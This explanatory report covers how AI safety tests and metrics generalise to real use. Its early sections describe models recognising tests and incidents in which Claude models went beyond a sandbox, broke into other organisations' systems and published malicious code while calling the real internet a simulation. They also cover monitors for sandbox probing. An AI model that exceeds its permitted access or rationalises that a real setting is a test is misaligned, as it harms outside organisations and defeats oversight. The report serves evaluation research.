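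How often a model recognises tests is a poor basis for correcting its misbehaviour rate, because two models could both suspect a test in 90% of cases and one could behave better as a result while the other behaves worse. Test recognition may also help explain why safety benchmarks that share a label agree only weakly, if models guess the purpose of some benchmarks and not others.

### Behaviour when the setting was real

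In Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario, the model had described the situation as fake in some way in every run with a severely harmful action. In 76% of such runs by Mythos 5, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people it met for bots or actors. These beliefs were largely correct, since the environment was a simulation, and the same models might have behaved well in a real one.

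The incidents that led Anthropic to build the scenario are evidence against that hope. In four cases, covering seven test runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, four Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The evaluators had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation while publishing a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

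Anthropic first took such statements at face value, but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly called new evidence a sign of the real internet at only 1% of its steps.

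The researchers then replayed parts of the incident, adding signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan. The share of replays in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. An unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from taking the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. The evidence therefore changed this model's stated belief much more than its behaviour, so evaluators can't safely discount harmful acts in a test on the grounds that the model called the setting fake.

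In another of the incidents, Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but acted on the assumption that it had permission. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (67%, compared with 69% without the evidence). A notice in the system's output that access was not allowed reduced the rate to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. At least for a model like this, making a staged test look more realistic might therefore matter less than matching what the model is told about its permissions in real use.

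The length of a test also matters. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A short test that puts the rules right before the decision could therefore give a much lower misbehaviour rate than a task lasting thousands of steps. All these replays began partway through a run in which the model was already heading towards a harmful action, so the percentages do not apply to fresh runs.

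AISI's own tests provide a misbehaviour rate from fresh runs in a real setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 attempted a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access that AISI had deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The rate in Anthropic's staged version was far higher, at 82%, but AISI did not use an adaptive auditor to draw out misbehaviour, and the two figures count different acts. The comparison supports Anthropic's warning that its staged rates are too high, and AISI's runs show that the behaviour also occurs outside simulations.

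The rate is much lower over a broader set of runs. After its incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from training, testing and related work, and found no further case as severe as the four it already knew. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. But most of those transcripts would have offered no opportunity for such an incident, and the risk is clearly much higher when a model is connected to the internet and given an impossible security task. Predicting incidents requires knowing both the rate under dangerous conditions and how often those conditions occur.

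Anthropic's tests before release had shown nothing this severe, but they had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic had also used the tests to compare two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had been trained to accept failure when a task was legitimately blocked. The version without this training scored slightly worse, though within the normal variation between training runs, and Anthropic released it because its staff found it more usable. The company now considers leaving out the training a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to the model's misalignment in the untested scenario despite making little difference to the average score.

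Newer models behave better in replications of these incidents. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested. Anthropic has evidence that training helps. It continued training an unfinished version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of exercises in respecting boundaries, and the resulting model scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. However, those scores also come from simulations, so the extra training might partly have taught the model how to behave in simulations.

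### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can avoid choosing scenario weights by taking the scenarios from real use. In 2025, OpenAI began building evaluations from production conversations. In a simple version, evaluators sample past conversations, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. A random sample contains common situations about as often as users produce them. The sampled conversations also look less like tests. GPT-5 judged that it was being evaluated in 10% of standard tests, and substantially less often in tests built from production conversations.

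OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) distinguishes between using safety tests to stress a model in situations that will hardly ever occur and using them to discover what kinds of misbehaviour a new model will show and how often. The paper describes traditional tests as still crucial for the first purpose, but argues that simulated deployment is a significant improvement for the second, partly because a set of hand-made tests may miss many of the uses that would lead a new model to misbehave.

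Sampling from real use has limits too. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no cases. Past conversations also reflect what people asked of an older model. Users give a more capable model longer tasks and more access, so the mix of tasks and access changes when the new model is released. An agent's work also depends on the websites, files and programs it encounters, and a simulation has to imitate these well enough that the model does not detect the simulation.

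There is better evidence that such tests predict whether real behaviour will improve or worsen than that they predict exact rates. After safety incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. Improvements on these tests were followed by safer behaviour in production. This suggests that the tests measured something relevant to real use, but a test can correctly predict an improvement and still overstate the rate of misbehaviour tenfold. OpenAI also changed its monitoring and training at the same time, so it is harder to tell how much the tests contributed.

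Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is a more direct check because it measures both rates, and it found a gap for every model. OpenAI has started to track this gap. The gap differed between models and was related to each model's interpretation of the test's purpose. Evaluators could correct for a stable gap, but here a correction based on one model may be wrong for another.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

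Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low as of July 2026, up from "very low" in its previous report. Besides measured misbehaviour, it bases this rating on claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations would probably have been noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations. The report's limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment confined to particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

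Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, assessed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

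The two organisations agree on the rating but disagree about how well the evidence supports it, and this disagreement matters more for future models. If the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, that conclusion becomes less secure with each more capable model, even if measured misbehaviour rates keep falling. The conclusion is more likely to hold for later models if the main reason is alignment training and safeguards.

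The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that nothing was redacted and that it did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. In a separate agreement, which Anthropic had announced in September, METR agreed to investigate the four cybersecurity incidents with much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic says that it does not rely on pre-release tests alone. It has added monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

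## How to test a metric under conditions it has not met

Before release, Anthropic never tested its models in the kind of security exercise in which they later broke into real systems. No evaluator can test every condition in advance, but an evaluator who tests a metric in a varied sample of conditions can estimate how it will do in others. The evaluator states the range of conditions the metric is meant to cover, samples from that range, and obtains a criterion in each sampled condition. The evaluator then estimates how much the metric's agreement with the criterion varies across conditions, and predicts the agreement in a condition left out of the analysis.

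### Choosing conditions and a criterion

Suppose a hospital group with 300 clinics wants an LLM judge to score AI-written summaries of consultations. An evaluator can list the clinics and draw 12 at random, whereas "any medical text" is too vague a range to sample from. If the evaluator instead chose clinics for convenience, such as those with the most digital records, their summaries might be the easiest for the judge to score.

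Metrics are often used much more widely than they were first tested. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) lists the data on which about ten common metrics were first validated. BLEU was validated on Chinese-to-English translation, and BERTScore on translation, image captions and paraphrases. Nearly all the original papers reported good agreement with human judgments, but they measured it on such different tasks and in such different ways that their results can't be compared.

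A pilot study can show which conditions matter. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot that covers the factors that vary in use. If the judge's scores depend heavily on the language but hardly on the medical specialty, the hospital group should spend more of its budget on languages.

Doctors in each sampled clinic then rate some of the summaries. With 80 rated summaries and a true correlation of 0.6, the measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so a difference of 0.1 between two clinics could easily be chance. When people cannot supply a criterion, researchers can sometimes create artificial data with known correct answers, as Chanin did for sparse autoencoders.

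### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach, who had introduced construct validity with Meehl, published generalizability theory with two colleagues in 1963. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + system effect + condition effect + interaction + error.

Suppose summarising system A scores 80 in a cardiology clinic and 60 in a psychiatry clinic, while system B scores 70 in both. The systems have the same average, so neither has a system effect. Scores average 75 in cardiology and 65 in psychiatry, and the difference is the condition effect. A therefore scores 5 points above expectation in cardiology and 5 below in psychiatry, and B does the reverse. These remainders combine interaction (a system doing unusually well or badly in a particular condition) with error (variation between repeats of the same trial), and only repeated trials can separate the two.

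With more systems and conditions, an evaluator can estimate the variance of each part. The generalizability coefficient for n conditions with r trials in each is

G = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sc/n + σ²_e/(n·r)),

where σ²_s is the variance between systems, σ²_sc the variance of the interaction and σ²_e the variance of the error. G is roughly the correlation to expect between the systems' averages in one random sample of n conditions and their averages in another.

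If the variances are 4 for systems, 3 for the interaction and 2 for error, one trial in one condition gives G = 4 / (4 + 3 + 2) = 0.44. One trial in each of ten conditions gives G = 4 / (4 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.89.

| Conditions | Trials in each | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.93 |

Repeating trials in a single condition cannot raise G above 4/7, or about 0.57, because repetition reduces only the error. Two trials in two different conditions give a higher G than any number of trials in one condition.

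G does not include the condition effect, because a hard clinic lowers every system's score by the same amount and so does not change their ranking. The effect does matter when scores are compared with a pass mark. If its variance is 6 and there are ten conditions, the equivalent coefficient for the scores themselves is 4 / (4 + 6/10 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.78.

A high G shows that rankings are stable over the sampled range, not that the metric is valid. A metric that only counted words could have a G close to 1. To check validity, the evaluator can apply the same analysis to the metric's errors (its scores minus the doctors' scores on the same scale). If the errors differ between systems in the same way everywhere, the metric favours some systems, and adding clinics will not average this out.

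### Judges, prompts and set-ups as conditions

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data to show the difference between stability and validity. Three simulated LLM judges rated 120 written requests for politeness and appropriateness, five times with each of four wordings of the instructions. Repeated runs of one judge with one wording agreed at about .93, but G for a single rating was only .74 once other judges and wordings counted as conditions. Four ratings by one judge, each with a different wording, raised G to .84, and four ratings from two judges with two wordings each raised it to .88.

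Kishore had also built in a fault that made the judges, but not the simulated human raters, reward longer answers. The judges' combined scores still correlated at .88 with the human average and passed the usual checks of agreement. The fault appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between judge and human scores with answer length. Neither a high G nor good overall agreement therefore rules out such faults, though the simulation cannot show how common they are.

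Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the theory to real benchmarks, with 350,000 scores that nine LLM judges gave to AI systems. If a benchmark uses only one judge, adding questions cannot raise G above

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj),

where σ²_sj is the variance of the interaction between systems and judges. For MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.60 when the range included all nine judges. Three of them were in the study only to test the effect of the judge, including a deliberately weak one. With the six current judges alone, the ceiling was 0.80. The same benchmark is therefore much more dependable if the claim is that its ranking holds for current judges rather than for any judge, which is why the evaluator has to state the range first.

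The question format mattered even more. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, the ceiling rose to 0.99. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators need to present each pair in both orders.

Anand also reports that the service running the judges stored its answers, so at first 99.8% of repeated requests returned an exact copy of an earlier reply. An evaluator who missed this would have estimated the error variance as zero.

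Estimates of G are imprecise when there are few systems or conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that passes a task to a model in several steps). The G of a combined safety score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anywhere from almost useless to quite dependable. Some interactions between model and scaffold were still clear. One scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the overall variation, so an evaluator who looked only at average effects would have missed these changes.

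### Predicting agreement in a new condition

Suppose the LLM judge's correlation with doctors averages 0.60 over the 12 clinics, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between clinics. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average over all clinics, while a prediction interval describes where the result for one new clinic is likely to fall. With m for the average, s for the standard deviation, k for the number of clinics and t for a multiplier of about 2, they are

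confidence interval: m ± t · s / √k

prediction interval: m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k).

| Clinics sampled | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.26 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.30 to 0.90 |

Sampling more clinics gives a more precise average but doesn't reduce the differences between clinics. A clinic about to adopt the judge therefore needs the prediction interval, which in this example is so wide that the judge could be excellent there or nearly useless. Some of the spread is noise from having only 80 ratings per clinic. Subtracting that noise reduces the standard deviation from 0.15 to about 0.13, so most of the differences between clinics are real.

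Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine trials of a treatment from different hospitals. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* warns that many readers mistakenly think the confidence interval for the average includes the spread between studies, and argues for reporting the whole distribution of effects. The simple prediction interval above assumes that results follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for correlations near 1. With only a handful of conditions, the estimate of the spread is also poor. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution with prediction intervals even where they are right 95% of the time on average.

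The evaluator can check predictions by leaving out one clinic at a time. Each time, the evaluator uses the other 11 clinics to set everything adjustable, such as the judge's instructions and pass mark, then predicts the agreement in the missing clinic and compares the prediction with the actual result. Splitting the summaries at random would be a weaker test, because every clinic would contribute to both halves. Clinics that closely resemble each other should be left out together. Patel and colleagues fitted their forecasts on one mathematics competition and tested them on another, so their test covered only a small change from familiar tasks.

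Twelve clinics are too few to confirm that a 95% interval covers 95% of clinics. If the results are independent, an interval with 95% coverage would contain all 12 of them 54% of the time, and one with only 80% coverage would contain at least 11 about 27% of the time.

### Measurement invariance

A correlation within each clinic cannot show whether a score of 70 means the same in two clinics. Measurement invariance is the requirement that equal ability, or equal quality, should yield equal expected scores in every group or condition. In an invented example, the judge scores summaries like this:

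English: score = 5 + 0.9 × quality

Spanish: score = −5 + 0.9 × quality.

A summary with a quality of 80 scores 77 in English and 67 in Spanish. With a pass mark of 70, the hospital would accept the English summary and reject an equally good Spanish one, even though the judge ranks summaries correctly within each language. If the slope in Spanish were 0.6 instead of 0.9, a real difference of 10 points between two systems would appear as 6 points in the Spanish scores instead of 9. Equal slopes are enough to compare differences between systems across languages, but a common pass mark also requires equal intercepts.

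To test for invariance, the evaluator can compare the judge's scores for English and Spanish summaries that doctors rated equally. The test relies on the doctors using the same standard in both languages, so bilingual raters would make it more convincing.

The equivalent test for a benchmark compares individual questions. Psychologists match people from two groups by ability and check whether both groups are equally likely to answer a question correctly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that this is hard with translated benchmarks for language models, because a model's ability may change with the language and so can't be used for matching. The paper instead checks whether the questions keep the same order, for example by difficulty, in every language version. This can find a badly translated question, but not a translation that makes every question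 harder by the same amount.

Invariance also matters when researchers give models tests designed for people. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers must test for invariance before treating a model's score on such a test as equivalent to a person's, and gives an example of a personality test that lacks it.

### Local metric accuracy

Collecting human ratings in every condition is expensive, so Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, instead make a system's output worse, for example by deleting a word, and check whether the metric scores the original higher. Local metric accuracy is the share of such pairs that the metric orders correctly within one context, such as the outputs of one system. An overall average can mislead, as they show with an invented example.

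| Context | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Metric C has the worst average but is the best choice in context Z. Metric B is the safest choice when the next context is unknown.

Deviyani and Diaz tested metrics for translation, speech recognition and ranking lists of items. In all three tasks, every metric's accuracy differed significantly between contexts. The order of the metrics by accuracy also changed in translation and ranking, but hardly at all in speech recognition. They suggest the order was more stable in speech recognition because a recording usually has one correct transcript, so the metrics all measure much the same thing, whereas a sentence can have many good translations.

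The changes in accuracy may partly come from the damage rather than the metrics. Deleting a word from a good translation creates an obvious fault, but it is hard to make a bad translation clearly worse, and accuracy did rise with the quality of the original translation. Modern systems also rarely drop words at random. Garland and Berger's test in Northern Sámi had the same weakness. The method is an easy way to find metrics that fail in a given context, but success with artificial damage is weak evidence that a metric will detect the errors that systems make.

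### AutoMetrics on tasks without a metric

For some tasks, no suitable metric exists. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that builds one from a description of the task and a small number of human ratings. A language model proposes criteria and writes instructions for LLM judges, and the program adds promising candidates from a bank of 48 existing metrics. A regression then weights the candidates by how well they predict the human ratings and keeps the most useful, usually five.

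Ryan and colleagues included three tasks that none of the metrics in the bank was designed for. The table gives Kendall correlations with human feedback. The existing metric is the one that did best on separate validation data, and the plain LLM judge used Qwen3-32B.

| Task | Best existing metric | Plain LLM judge | AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
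| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.334 |
| Code completion | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.160 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 | −0.034 |

The first column is direct evidence about coverage. Even the most promising existing metric for each task agreed poorly with people. AutoMetrics clearly improved on this for product descriptions, but its gain on code was negligible. For travel plans, it did well with one language model and failed with the other. That task had only 37 training examples, and the results varied widely from run to run.

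On the larger datasets, performance levelled off at about 80 human ratings, which most projects could collect. But the ratings have to come from the new task, and the program builds a different metric each time. The results therefore show that a new metric can be built from few ratings, not that a metric built for one task works on another. Ryan and colleagues also found that metrics built with one language model worked less well when another model ran them.

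### Using a metric to save human ratings

An evaluator can also use a metric in a new condition without assuming that it is accurate there. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call their method prediction-powered evaluation. People rate a small random sample of texts, the metric scores a much larger number, and the rated sample serves to correct the metric. In its simplest form, the estimated lead of system A over system B is

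metric's lead on the unrated texts + (human lead − metric's lead) on the rated texts.

Suppose the metric puts A ahead by 6 points on 800 summaries that doctors have not rated. On 80 that they have rated, the metric puts A ahead by 5 points, but the doctors' ratings put A ahead by 2. The corrected estimate is 6 + (2 − 5) = 3 points. The full method also multiplies the metric's scores by a weight, which falls towards zero if the metric correlates weakly with the doctors' ratings.

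Gao and colleagues tested this on WMT translations that all had human scores, so they could compare each estimate with the true difference. When they used only GEMBA, the LLM judge, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals from the combined method contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

The share of human ratings that a metric saves is roughly the square of the correlation between its score differences and the human ones. A correlation of 0.8 saves about 64% of the ratings, while a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. If a metric generalises badly to a new clinic, the hospital therefore has to collect more human ratings, but it does not reach a wrong conclusion.

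This protection holds only if the rated summaries are a random sample from the same clinic, so every new condition needs a fresh set of ratings. In simulations with few ratings, the standard significance test produced too many false positives, and Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. All their evidence on real data comes from translation.

### Variants and repeated trials

All the methods so far summarise a metric or a system with some kind of average, but some users need a system that succeeds every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

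The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five got at least one correct answer in every family, so they were evidently able to answer the questions.

Much of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the variants were harder than the original questions. But it does show that a system can look worse to someone who automates a task and cannot check each result than to someone who needs one good answer.

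The scores probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, so a hospital that uses a model only for text would learn more from the score on text questions alone than from the overall score.

### Unsampled conditions and unreliable criteria

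Generalizability coefficients and prediction intervals apply to the range from which the evaluator sampled, and most studies do not sample at random. In *APEX*, Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested a metric for generated images on everyday scenes, skin lesions, faces, chest X-rays, satellite images and AI-generated pictures. The selection is unusually wide, but they picked the six domains by hand, so no formula can turn the results into a prediction for an untested domain such as microscope images.

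Some conditions are missing because nobody has thought of them. Before WMT25, few translation systems wrote in the wrong script, so a prediction interval based on earlier years would not have accounted for metrics that fail to detect this error. The best protection is to keep collecting a few human ratings while a metric is in use. Thirty ratings in a new clinic give a standard error of about 0.12 for a correlation of 0.6, which is small enough to detect that a metric has stopped working but too large to detect that it has become slightly worse.

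The cost of a criterion limits how many conditions evaluators can sample. Testing a metric at twelve clinics with 80 ratings each takes 960 ratings from doctors, and the biomedical translation test needed linguists with medical experience. Evaluators therefore tend to know most about how a metric performs where ratings are cheap, which may not be where mistakes do the most harm.

Human judgements also vary between conditions. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and found repeated concerns about raters' expertise, the choice of rating scale and inconsistent criteria. Oliva and colleagues describe how a metric's agreement with human ratings can also change with the reference texts. In one comparison of news summaries, replacing the original reference summaries with ones by freelance writers improved a ROUGE metric's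 correlation with human ratings of faithfulness.

A metric can agree less with human ratings in a new condition because the ratings are less reliable, even if the metric is no worse. Suppose an LLM judge's scores correlate with doctors' ratings at 0.65 in cardiology and 0.50 in psychiatry, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.87 in cardiology and 0.50 in psychiatry. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the reliability corrects for noise in the ratings and gives 0.70 and 0.71. The judge would then be about equally good in both specialties, and a hospital using it should improve its psychiatric ratings before replacing the judge.

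This correction requires that in every clinic at least two doctors rate some of the same summaries, and it removes only random disagreement. If cardiologists look for missing test results and psychiatrists care most about tone, their ratings measure different things, and no correction makes the two correlations comparable. The hospital then has to decide what a good summary is before it can test whether the metric measures that in every clinic.
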